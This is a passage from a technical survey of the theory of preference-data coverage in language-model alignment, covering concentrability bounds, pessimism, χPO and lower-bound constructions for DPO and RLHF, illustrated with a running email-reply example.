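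Cross-entropy can put datasets in the wrong order by distance from the target policy, because it measures the mismatch between the data and the model. In the example, data from the reference policy have a cross-entropy of 0.33 and data from the stronger model have one of 3.95, but the stronger model's data are closer to the target at $\beta = 0.25$.

Cross-entropy is more useful as a check on the reweighting method, which assumes that the reference policy wrote the data. The developer can sample fresh responses from the reference policy and compare their cross-entropy with that of the dataset. A clear difference in either direction means the assumption is false. For example, a dataset made up only of brush-offs would have a cross-entropy of 0.11, well below the reference policy's own 0.33. Similar values are only weak evidence for the assumption, because a response as rare as the dated apology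 barely affects the average.

Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing the candidate model that best covers a dataset. It compares each model with each rival by counting the responses in the dataset to which the rival gives at least $N$ times the probability that the model does. The winner is the model whose largest count against any rival is smallest. The tournament needs no source probabilities, but it only ranks models against each other and does not measure the distance to the target.

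Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, the developer can replace the learned reward with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests. This removes the circularity, because the measurement no longer depends on the reward model's estimates for rare responses. Malladi and colleagues use pass@$K$, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses is correct, as a stand-in for the coverage profile. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^K$. When $p$ is 0.001, a correct response appears in 1.6 percent of batches of 16 and in 63 percent of batches of 1,000.

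Sampling can still miss rare responses. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model that fails a question in all of 1,024 independent attempts may still have a success probability of up to about 0.29 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The dated apology has a probability of 0.1 percent, well below that bound, so the same number of samples could miss it.

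## Proofs that good coverage limits the loss

The theorems that connect this distance to how well training turns out grew out of offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from records of past decisions, such as patients' treatments, and cannot try anything new. Researchers in that field call the distance concentrability. A policy's concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of how often the policy would produce the pair to how often the pair occurs in the records. The strictest condition sets a single limit on this ratio for every possible policy, and Song and colleagues credit it to a 2008 paper by Munos and Szepesvári. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is one action, so the coefficient is the largest ratio from the last section, and the strictest condition is all-policy coverage.

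### How far a reward error can grow

A developer with a preference dataset can fit a reward $\hat r$ that is accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Write $e = \hat r - r$ for its error. Under some other policy $\pi$, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\,e^2\right] \le \max_y\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^2\big].$$

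The equality reweights the data to resemble the output of $\pi$, and the inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one. If the largest ratio is 100, the mean squared error can be 100 times as large on the output of $\pi$ as on the data, and its square root 10 times as large. The last section's bound with the average ratio $C$ uses the same change of distribution.

To get from this error to the loss, let $\hat J$ be the objective $J$ with $\hat r$ in place of $r$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes $\hat J$. Then

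$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}|e| + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|e|.$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$. The KL terms cancel in the other two brackets, which leaves only reward errors. Good coverage of the target keeps the error under $\pi^*$ small. The error under $\hat\pi$ depends on which policy training returns, which is unknown beforehand, so the simplest proofs assume coverage of every policy that training could return.

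This requirement can make the error bound much looser even when the target is close to the data. In the harder email example from the last section, with $\beta = 1$ and a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1 on the data, the largest ratio for the target is 17, so the error under the target is at most 0.41. A policy that always gives the dated apology has a ratio of 1,000, so the bound on its error is 3.2, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

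### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why error in the learned policy's estimated reward is harder to control than error in the best policy's. The best policy does not depend on the dataset, so chance errors in its estimated reward are as likely to be positive as negative. Training uses the dataset to select a policy with high estimated reward, so the learned policy tends to favour actions whose sampled rewards were high by chance. Suppose 100 actions all have a true reward of 0 and the dataset contains one trial of each, with standard normal noise. The action with the highest recorded reward will appear to be worth about 2.5. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, and they call the error under the best policy intrinsic uncertainty.

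The effect can ruin learning even when the data look excellent. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the dataset, while the other actions give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these poor actions appears only once and happens to give 1, a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will choose it. They prove that for any dataset size from 500 up, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least 91 percent of the data and this learner's expected reward is still almost 0.3 below the best action's.

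The remedy is pessimism, in which the learner subtracts from each estimated reward a penalty $b$ that is large where data are scarce, and then picks the action with the highest penalized score. With 1,000 samples and three actions, the formula that Rashidinejad and colleagues use gives a penalty of 2.09 to the lucky action, which has one observation, and 0.07 to the good action, which has 900. The lucky action's score falls from 1 to $-1.09$, while the good action's score falls only from 0.5 to 0.43.

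The proof takes one line. If $b$ is at least as large as the true error everywhere, then $\hat r - b$ never exceeds the true reward, so the learner cannot overestimate the policy it picks. Only the penalty on the best policy's actions remains:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b].$$

Jin and colleagues prove this in a general setting with sequential decisions. Their result does not depend on how badly the data cover other policies. For a single choice among actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues derive a rate from the inequality. With $N$ samples, the expected loss is at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $C^*$ is one divided by the best action's share of the data. The same bound holds for the loss relative to any other fixed action, with that action's share in place of the best action's.

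Their bound for several prompts is more informative about data that lie very close to the best policy. With $S$ prompts it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

Suppose there are 10 prompts and 10,000 labels, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the data came from the best policy, $C^*$ is 1 and the bound on the loss is 0.001. The bound is 0.03 at $C^* = 2$ and 0.32 at $C^* = 100$. The single-policy distance appears directly in the formula as $C^*$, and reducing it from 2 to 1 shrinks the bound by a factor of about 30, while reducing it from 100 to 2 shrinks the bound by a factor of only about 10.

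Both results use direct rewards, whereas alignment data contain comparisons. A harder problem is that the penalty for a single choice depends on counts of how often each action occurs, and a language model hardly ever produces the same long response twice. Huang and colleagues object that earlier pessimistic algorithms for large models either are too abstract to implement faithfully or rest on unrealistic assumptions about the model.

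### What DPO and online RLHF need

DPO and ordinary RLHF do not subtract such a penalty, and the guarantees that Song and colleagues prove for them require the data to cover more than the target policy.

For DPO they assume that the reference policy wrote the data, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward is bounded. They judge the trained model by its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, as in the derivation of DPO. If the mean squared error of this implicit reward is $\varepsilon$ over the reference policy's responses, and no policy has a ratio to the reference above $C_{\text{glo}}$, then

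$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The proof applies the change of distribution above to pairs of responses. One response in each pair comes from the target and the other from the DPO policy, while the data draw both from the reference. The ratio for a pair is the product of two ratios, at most $C_{\text{glo}}^2$, and the square root reduces it to $C_{\text{glo}}$. Huang and colleagues obtain a smaller factor by comparing each response with a fresh one from the reference policy, so that only one ratio enters at a time. Their bound still depends on the learned policy's coverage as well as the target's, but it grows only with the square root of these coverage coefficients. In the email example, this multiplies the error by some number in the tens instead of 1,000.

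Online RLHF gets a better guarantee if its learned rewards are bounded. Suppose they always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy scores at least as well on $\hat J$ as the reference policy does, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r] \le 2R'.$$

Training can therefore only end at a policy inside a KL ball of radius $2R'/\beta$ around the reference policy, so the data only has to cover policies in that ball. Song and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the largest ratio inside the ball and $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's mean squared error.

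How much this helps depends on $\beta$. In the email example, rewards span a range of 3, so we can centre them and set $R' = 1.5$. At $\beta = 1$ the radius is 3, and the largest ratio in the ball is about 530, compared with 1,000 over all policies. At $\beta = 0.25$ the radius is 12. Every policy in the example is within 6.9 of the reference, so the ball contains them all and the advantage over DPO disappears. The restriction to a ball matters more for a real model's long responses, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is too large to be useful.

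Song and colleagues justify assuming bounded rewards by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's output. DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit because it is the logarithm of a ratio that can be arbitrarily large or small. They also consider an ideal version of DPO that first discards every policy outside the ball, which has the same guarantee as RLHF. So RLHF's advantage in the proof comes from confining the policy to the ball, and training on fresh samples is one way to do that.

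Both coefficients depend on how well the data cover every policy in the ball, so they differ from the distance between the target policy and the data. If the data cover the target well but cover some other policy in the ball poorly, both bounds will be large. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary RLHF cannot achieve a useful guarantee from coverage of the target alone, because the KL divergence between two policies can be small even when the ratio of their probabilities is enormous for some responses.

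### The χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues designed χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO) to obtain pessimism without counting anything. It replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with a new function of the probability ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

For each pair, the loss replaces DPO's $\beta\log z_w - \beta\log z_l$ with $\beta\phi(z_w) - \beta\phi(z_l)$ and clips the new difference to a fixed range. The rest of the loss is unchanged.

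Huang and colleagues show that the trained χPO policy exactly maximizes its own implicit reward, $\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus $\beta$ times the sum of its χ² and KL divergences from the reference policy. The χ² term provides the pessimism. The KL term keeps every probability above zero, which the derivation requires, and any positive weight on this term is sufficient.

To see why χ² is the right shape, recall that a reward error of $e$ on the data can grow to about $e\sqrt{C}$ under a policy with average ratio $C$. The χ² penalty charges that policy about $\beta C$. Leaving constants aside, the most by which training can overrate any policy after the penalty is

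$$e\sqrt{C} - \beta C \le \frac{e^2}{4\beta}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $C$, so the bound does not depend on the coverage of the policy that training returns, just as it did not with the penalty $b$. A KL penalty cannot remove this dependence. The last section described a policy with a KL divergence of 0.30 from the data and an average ratio of 28,500. If that data source were the reference policy, the reward error could grow by a factor of 169, yet at $\beta = 1$ the KL penalty would be 0.30. The χ² penalty, with the factor of one half in Huang and colleagues' definition, would exceed 14,000.

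Their theorem concerns the mean true reward, $G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, with no KL term subtracted. With high probability, and for every comparator policy $\pi'$ at once,

$$G(\pi') - G(\hat\pi) \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')}{n}} + \beta\,C(\pi') + \frac{\kappa^2}{\beta n}.$$

$n$ is the number of pairs, and $C(\pi')$ is the comparator's average ratio to the reference policy, which again generated the data. The factor $\kappa$ grows with the range of the rewards and the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes that the candidates include the best policy under the mixed penalty and that their implicit rewards are bounded. For a given comparator, a suitable $\beta$ makes the whole bound of order $\kappa\sqrt{C(\pi')/n}$.

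A developer cannot find that $\beta$ from the data, because it depends on the unknown true reward. The developer can instead set $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which still gives a guarantee against every comparator, but the bound then grows with $C(\pi')$ rather than $\sqrt{C(\pi')}$.

The comparator can be any policy, not only the KL-regularized target $\pi^*$. If we choose $\pi^*$, the target-data distance enters the bound as an average ratio, and a distant target makes the guarantee weak. The guarantee is strongest when we choose the reference policy, because the ratio is then 1. With enough data, χPO should therefore not end up much worse than the reference policy it started from. So when the target-data distance is large, χPO can fall far short of $\pi^*$ and still have almost no risk of making the model worse.

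χPO also aims somewhere else. In the email example at $\beta = 0.25$, with the true rewards and unlimited data, it would give the brush-off 67 percent of the time, the plain apology 32 percent and the dated apology 1 percent, compared with 96 percent under the KL-regularized target. The dated apology becomes only ten times as common as in the reference policy. Mean reward rises from 0.10 to 0.35, far below the 2.92 of $\pi^*$. A smaller $\beta$ would move χPO closer to the dated apology, but the ratio can grow only in proportion to $1/\beta$, while under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially.

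### Faster rates for the regularized objective

In the bounds so far, the number of samples needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a poorly covered target is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. It can be far smaller when policies are judged by $J$, which includes the KL penalty. A policy's shortfall on $J$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$, and near its minimum the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference between the two policies. In the email example with $\beta = 1$, underrating the dated apology by 0.2 lowers $J$ by 0.00029, and underrating it by 0.1 lowers $J$ by only 0.00008.

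Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use this curvature to prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ samples are enough under single-policy coverage. (A contextual bandit is a problem with one prompt, one response and one reward.) Their algorithm fits a reward by least squares, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and puts the result into the formula for $\pi^*$. The proof begins with the inequality

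$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\gamma}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is some policy between the learned policy and the target. The error appears squared, which explains the faster rate, but without further argument the unknown $\pi_\gamma$ would require coverage of many policies. Pessimism removes it. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$, moving from the target towards the learned policy takes probability away from the responses that $\hat r$ underrates most. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the target itself, and the proof can replace $\pi_\gamma$ with $\pi^*$.

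Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by how well labels on the data determine the reward elsewhere. For each response, they calculate how much two candidate reward functions can differ there if they nearly agree on the data, then average this over the target's responses. If the reward in the email example is known to be proportional to a feature with values 0, 1 and 3, their coefficient is 3.5 at $\beta = 1$ and about 80 at $\beta = 0.25$, compared with largest density ratios of 17 and 963. They note that on such easy problems their algorithm can need fewer samples than the worst-case rate for the same density ratio.

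The fast rate takes time to set in. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider $S$ prompts and $A$ possible responses that share no structure, and find two regimes:

$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{SAC}{\beta n} \;\text{ if } n \gg \frac{SAC}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{loss} \approx \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}} \;\text{ if } n \ll \frac{SAC}{\beta^2},$$

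where $C$ is now the target's largest ratio, and constants and logarithms are again omitted. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For the email example, we have to divide the rewards and $\beta$ by 3, since their theory has rewards between 0 and 1. The switch then comes at about 460 samples for $\beta = 1$ and at about 416,000 for $\beta = 0.25$. A distant target thus raises the loss at a given sample size and also postpones the point at which the loss starts to fall quickly.

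Ji and colleagues compare this with a bound by Wu and colleagues (2025) for an algorithm that uses no pessimism. That bound also has the fast rate, but with a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$ in place of the coverage coefficient. This factor is the last section's upper limit on the largest ratio, and it can be far above that ratio.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a result for strongly convex penalties, whose curvature stays above a fixed positive level however large the probability ratio becomes. The χ² penalty and the mixture in χPO are strongly convex, but KL is not, because its curvature falls toward zero as the ratio grows. For strongly convex penalties, about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ samples suffice without a coverage condition or pessimism, apart from a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.

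In the no-coverage theorem, however, success means a high score on the objective that includes the strong penalty. That penalty keeps both the learned policy and the best policy close to the reference, so the data always cover them. In the example above, the optimum under χPO's penalty gives the dated apology only 1 percent of the time, so a learner that matches it earns little reward. Huang and colleagues study nearly the same penalty but measure success by plain reward, and the distance reappears as the term $\beta\,C(\pi')$. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee high reward from distant data.

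Zhao and colleagues also checked the contrast in simulations, where they gave a learner linear features and varied how much of the data came from the worst actions. Under KL regularization, the loss curves for different levels of coverage stayed apart by a steady margin as the sample grew. Under χ² regularization, they nearly coincided once the sample was large enough. With images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the gap under KL shrank as the sample grew, and the gap under χ² closed sooner.

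A $1/\varepsilon$ rate is possible with the KL penalty in either direction. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, obtain it for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is also not strongly convex. Their sample bound still contains the target's coverage, and for problems without shared structure the bound grows with the square of the largest ratio.

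### Applying the bounds to a single run

These proofs give an upper bound on the loss. If the dataset is large and covers the target policy well, and the setup meets the proofs' assumptions, a developer can rule out a large loss. When coverage is poor, the bound is high, and the actual loss may be anywhere below it.

At the dataset sizes developers use, the bound on the loss is often too high to rule anything out. In Huang and colleagues' theorem, $\kappa$ contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. In the email example, the range is 3 and the factor is 403. Even if the theorem's unstated constant were 1, the bound would drop below the full range of rewards only once $n$ exceeded about $163{,}000 \times C \times L$, where $L$ is the logarithm of the number of candidate policies divided by the permitted probability of failure. With $L = 10$, that is more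 than two million pairs for the target at $\beta = 1$, and 1.5 billion at $\beta = 0.25$. Real runs succeed with far less data, so their success must depend on something these bounds leave out.

One possible explanation is where the reward errors fall. The bounds allow for the worst case, where the errors fall on the responses most underrepresented in the data. In a real run, the errors may be spread more evenly, or generalization may keep them small.

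The proofs also assume that training finds the best policy for its loss, whereas developers stop after a set number of updates. No bound in this section includes training time, so we can't use them to predict whether quality will peak and then decline during training. Several of the proofs also assume that the reference policy generated the data, which is false for many public datasets.

The bounds can still be a rough guide to which of two runs is riskier. If a developer keeps the same dataset and lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25, the average ratio for the KL-regularized target rises from 1.44 to 927, and χPO's best upper bound on the loss relative to that target rises about 25-fold. However, the run with the smaller upper bound may still have the larger loss. Proving that a poorly covered target must lead to some loss requires a lower bound on the loss or a constructed example of failure.

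## Proofs of failure when coverage is poor

Huang and colleagues separate two reasons that training on poorly matched data can fail. The first is that the dataset may lack information that every method would need, and whether it does depends on the distance between the target policy and the data. The second is that a particular method may misuse the information in the dataset, which can happen even when the data cover the target well.

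### A response the data never contain

The best-known example of misuse is a three-response problem by Song and colleagues. In terms of the email example, suppose the data come from the reference policy, which gives the brush-off 90 percent of the time, gives a plain apology 10 percent of the time, and never insults the professor. With a reward of 0 for the brush-off, 1 for the apology, and $\beta = 1$, the target gives the brush-off 77 percent of the time and the apology 23 percent. It never produces the insult, because reweighting a probability of zero leaves it at zero. No response is more than about 2.3 times as likely under the target as in the data, so the data cover the target very well.

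Now multiply both of the target's probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and give the remaining 9.5 percent to the insult. The implicit reward of this new policy is wrong by only 0.1 on each response in the data, a mean squared error of 0.01. But the reference policy never produces the insult, so the new policy's KL divergence from it is infinite and its score on $J$ is minus infinity. The DPO loss is the same for this policy as for the target, because it depends only on the difference between two log ratios, and both have fallen by 0.1.

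The amount of probability that can shift to the insult depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the same reward error of 0.1 frees 33 percent. IPO has the same weakness even if training reaches the exact minimum of its idealized loss, because that loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two recorded responses. Ordinary RLHF with a bounded reward model avoids the problem because it reweights the reference policy, so any response with zero probability under that policy stays at zero.

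A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so the infinity is an artefact of the example. If the target gave the insult a probability of one in a hundred million, the shortfall would be 1.4, which is still more than the difference in reward between an apology and a brush-off.

Song and colleagues also construct a case in which the reference policy can produce every response. Suppose it gives the insult once in 10,000 responses, and DPO's implicit reward is exact except that it overrates the insult by 10. The mean squared error on the data is again 0.01, but at $\beta = 1$ the resulting policy insults the professor 65 percent of the time. A reward model clipped to a range of 3 could overrate the insult by at most 3, which would keep insults below 0.2 percent of responses. At $\beta = 0.25$, they could reach 72 percent even with clipping.

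In both cases the target policy is harmless and close to the data. The failure comes from other policies that fit the data about equally well, which is why the DPO guarantee in the last section required coverage of every policy that training could return.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output the policy in the three-response example. Song and colleagues do report a simulation that gives some evidence that it might. They trained DPO on 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from half of a set of 500 responses with unrelated rewards, and the average probability of the other half rose during training.

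That result probably depends on how the policy is parameterized. If each response has its own softmax logit (a number whose exponential is proportional to the response's probability), a plain gradient step on the DPO loss raises the winner's logit and lowers the loser's by the same amount. If all responses start with equal probabilities, these steps can't raise an unseen response's probability above its initial value. This limit doesn't apply to a language model, because its responses share weights.

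### Adding a supervised loss

A natural fix is to add a supervised loss that rewards the model for keeping the reference policy's responses probable. This works in the three-response example because the DPO loss is the same however much probability the model gives the insult, and the supervised loss is lowest when the model gives it none.

Several groups proposed this combination, known as DPO+SFT, as a form of pessimism. They start with the goal of choosing the policy with the best worst-case score over the reward functions that fit the labels well. That is hard to do with a language model, so they reverse the order of optimization, finding the reward function whose best policy scores lowest and returning that policy. This problem simplifies to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss.

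The reversal can change the resulting policy. Suppose a reference policy gives two responses, A and B, equally often, and only two reward functions fit the data. One assigns a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B, and the other swaps these values. The cautious rule produces a policy that gives each response half the time, so its expected reward is one half under either function. The reversed rule must pick one of the two functions, and with a small $\beta$ it returns a policy that nearly always gives the response with the higher reward under that function. If the other function is the true one, the policy's expected reward is close to 0.

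If the set of candidates also contained the average of the two reward functions, the best policy for that average would score lowest, and the reversed rule would return the even split. In general, the reversal is safe when the set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The reward functions a neural network can represent do not form a convex set. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO+SFT has no guarantee based on coverage of a single policy, even when the original cautious rule has one. A supervised loss may still help in practice, but a developer can't assume that it makes DPO safe whenever the data cover the target.

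### Chance errors on rare responses

In the examples by Song and colleagues, an adversary in effect chooses the worst policy that fits the data. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, looked for failures that occur with a fixed probability under realistic restrictions. They object that earlier proofs relied on unbounded rewards, on parameters that change even though no sample involves them, or on events whose probability approaches zero. Their examples have three possible responses, and both the true rewards and the logits of the softmax policy must lie between 0 and 1.

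Rashidinejad and Tian call one kind of failure Type I reward hacking. In their example, the starting model gives each of three responses equally often. A good response makes up more than half of the data, while a poor one is so rare that it may appear in only one pair. If the poor response wins that comparison by chance, DPO raises its logit as far as the limit allows, because no other pair provides evidence against it. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10 percent, the trained policy's reward is at least 0.15 lower than that of the best policy of its kind.

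That figure equals 27 percent times 37 percent. A response that is worse than its competitor by 1 wins 27 percent of their comparisons, and 37 percent is roughly the chance that a response expected once in a dataset appears exactly once. The result holds for any dataset of two or more pairs, but the poor response has to be correspondingly rarer in a larger dataset, because at a fixed frequency it would eventually collect enough labels to correct the mistake.

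The proof covers DPO, IPO and a variant called SimPO at any strength of regularization, and χPO for $\beta$ up to one third. χPO's guarantee from the last section still holds, because it assumes that the data came from the reference policy. In this proof, the data came from another source, which rarely produced a response that the reference policy gives a third of the time. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy therefore provides little protection against overrating that response.

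Type II reward hacking is the opposite case, in which a good response that is rare in the data loses by chance. In this example, the starting model is already the best policy available and often gives the good response. Training lowers that response's probability, and the model ends more than 0.1 below where it started, again with a probability of at least 10 percent. The methods that fail include DPO+SFT, no matter how heavily the developer weights the supervised loss.

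Type II is the clearest proof in this literature that offline training can make a good model worse. The best policy is identical to the reference policy, so the distance between them is zero, and the danger can be detected only by comparing the policy with the data. A developer who reuses a public dataset written by a weaker model may be in much the same position.

### What no learner can recover

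A better algorithm might avoid all the failures above, but it could not make up for missing information. In the harder email example, about one in seven datasets of 1,000 pairs contains no dated apology. Such a dataset looks the same whether the dated apology's true reward is 3 or 0, so any method must return the same policy in both cases.

At $\beta = 0.25$, a learner that assumes a reward of 0 falls short by 0.82 on $J$ if the reward is really 3, and a learner that assumes 3 falls short by 2.07 if the reward is really 0. At $\beta = 1$, the same mistakes lead to shortfalls of only 0.01 and 0.03, because the target gives the dated apology at most 1.7 percent of the time. The dataset is the same in all these cases, and only the target's distance from it changes.

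Kim and colleagues describe earlier proofs of this type, in which a learner may need about as many samples as the coverage coefficient before it sees the best response even once. They wanted to know what happens after that point, when the data contain some of everything. Their theorem applies to any method that learns only from labelled pairs drawn from the starting model. For the hardest target in a certain family,

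$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big] \gtrsim \min\left(\frac{C}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of rare responses, and $C$ is the worst feature-level coverage of the target by any policy within a given distance of it.

The starting model in the construction gives one common response almost all the time and splits a small probability $q$ equally among $d$ rare responses. The target is close to uniform over all the responses, so it nearly always gives responses that the starting model seldom gives. Each rare response appears in about $2qn/d$ of the $n$ pairs, so the squared error in its estimated reward is of order $d/(qn)$. The KL error has the same order because the target gives every response about the same weight, and $d/q$ is the $C$ of the theorem.

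To show that no method can do better, Kim and colleagues build a very large family of possible targets. Each target slightly raises the logits of half the rare responses and slightly lowers those of the other half. If these changes are small enough, different targets produce almost indistinguishable datasets, and Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, implies that any method picks the wrong target at least half the time.

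Suppose 10 rare responses share 1 percent of the starting model's output, so that $C$ is about 1,000. With a million pairs, about 20,000 contain a rare response, and the bound on the KL error is 0.001 if we ignore constants. Below 100,000 pairs, the bound stays at its cap of $1/d^2$, which is 0.01, because all the targets in the family are close to one another. The theorem thus proves that small errors disappear slowly when coverage is poor, but it can't establish a large failure like the one with the missing dated apology.

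If another model wrote the responses, the bound uses that model's coverage instead. A source that gave all 11 responses equally often would raise $q$ from 1 percent to 91 percent, and about 11,000 pairs would then give the same bound as a million did before. The distance between the target and the starting model would stay the same, so it could not have predicted the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the shortfall itself for bandits with a KL penalty. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to bring the shortfall below $\varepsilon$ is at least of order

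$$\frac{C^*\log\mathcal{N}}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

where $C^*$ is the target's largest ratio and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many reward functions are possible. An earlier bound had the same form without $C^*$. In the email example, moving from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies $C^*$ by 57 and $1/\beta$ by 4, so the worst-case requirement grows about 230-fold. They obtain similar results when the learner sees comparisons instead of rewards.

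This lower bound nearly matches their upper bound from the last section. The two bounds use different coverage coefficients, and neither coefficient is always at most a constant multiple of the other. The bounds by Ji and colleagues leave no such gap for problems without shared structure. Any worst-case guarantee for the KL-regularized objective must therefore depend on the distance from the target policy to the data.

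### Full coverage with a limited policy class

Song and colleagues showed that coverage of all policies is enough for DPO if its implicit reward is accurate on the data. Gopalan and colleagues argue that such coverage is not sufficient. In their example, DPO fails even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, because the model has too few parameters to represent the target.

Gopalan and colleagues start by describing DPO as a projection. The policies a model can represent correspond to a limited set of implicit reward functions. With unlimited labels, DPO picks the function in that set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of responses by its frequency in the data. If the set contains the true reward, the frequencies don't matter. If it doesn't, DPO can't match all the true preferences, and the most frequent pairs dominate the result. A language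 model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so they consider this misspecification normal.

In their example, the best, middle and worst responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the starting model gives each a third of the time. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the middle, best and worst responses in the proportions $e^{\theta} : e^{-\theta} : 1$. Relative to the worst response, raising $\theta$ therefore makes the middle response more likely and the best response less likely by the same factor. If nearly all the pairs compare the middle response with the worst, DPO raises $\theta$ to match those labels and makes the best response less likely.

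The table gives the result at $\beta = 1$ for different mixtures of pairs.

| Pairs in the data | Share of best response in data | Best / middle / worst after DPO | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | – | 33% / 33% / 33% | 2.00 |
| All three pairs equally common | 33% | 48% / 21% / 31% | 2.17 |
| Middle–worst ten times as common as each other pair | 8% | 21% / 47% / 32% | 1.90 |
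| Almost only middle–worst | near 0 | 9% / 67% / 24% | 1.85 |
| Best policy for $J$ with one parameter | – | 66% / 9% / 25% | 2.42 |

RLHF with an accurate reward model would reach the last row. Gopalan and colleagues point out that with such a model, RLHF can never lower the mean reward, whatever the policy class.

The example does not contradict the theorem by Song and colleagues, because it drops the theorem's assumption that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses. Full coverage keeps a small error from growing, but it doesn't make the error small. With one parameter, the mean squared error over the three responses is at least 0.5, even if we ignore constant shifts, and in the worst mixture it is 2. The largest possible ratio to the reference policy is 3, so the theorem allows a loss of about $3\sqrt{2}$, or 4.2, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

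"Full coverage" here also refers to the starting model, and the data are lopsided. Independent draws from that model would make all three pairs equally common, and DPO would then improve the model, although by less than RLHF. So part of the failure comes from a gap between target and data, but the gap need not be large. In the ten-to-one mixture, the unrestricted target gives the best response 67 percent of the time, eight times its share of the data. The ratio was higher, at 17, in the harder email example at $\beta = 1$, where missing the rare response did almost no harm. Mean reward starts to fall at a less lopsided mixture, once middle–worst pairs are about 3.7 times as common as each of the others.

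### Correct extrapolation to an unseen response

Shared parameters can also rescue a run that has no coverage in the usual sense. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses described by two features, $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. The data contain only the first two responses. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the best response is the one that never appears. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen response the worst.)

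The three responses are evenly spaced in their features, so the gap of 4.5 between the two recorded ones implies that the unseen response is better by another 4.5. At $\beta = 1$, a policy trained by DPO on enough data gives the unseen response 99 percent of the time. The probability of the response that wins nearly every recorded comparison falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

In this example, DPO correctly lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing responses, a pattern that developers often notice and may treat as a sign of trouble. The largest ratio between target and data and the KL divergence from data to target are both infinite. But feature-level coverage is about 0.05 if the two recorded responses are equally common, which correctly indicates that the data are sufficient.

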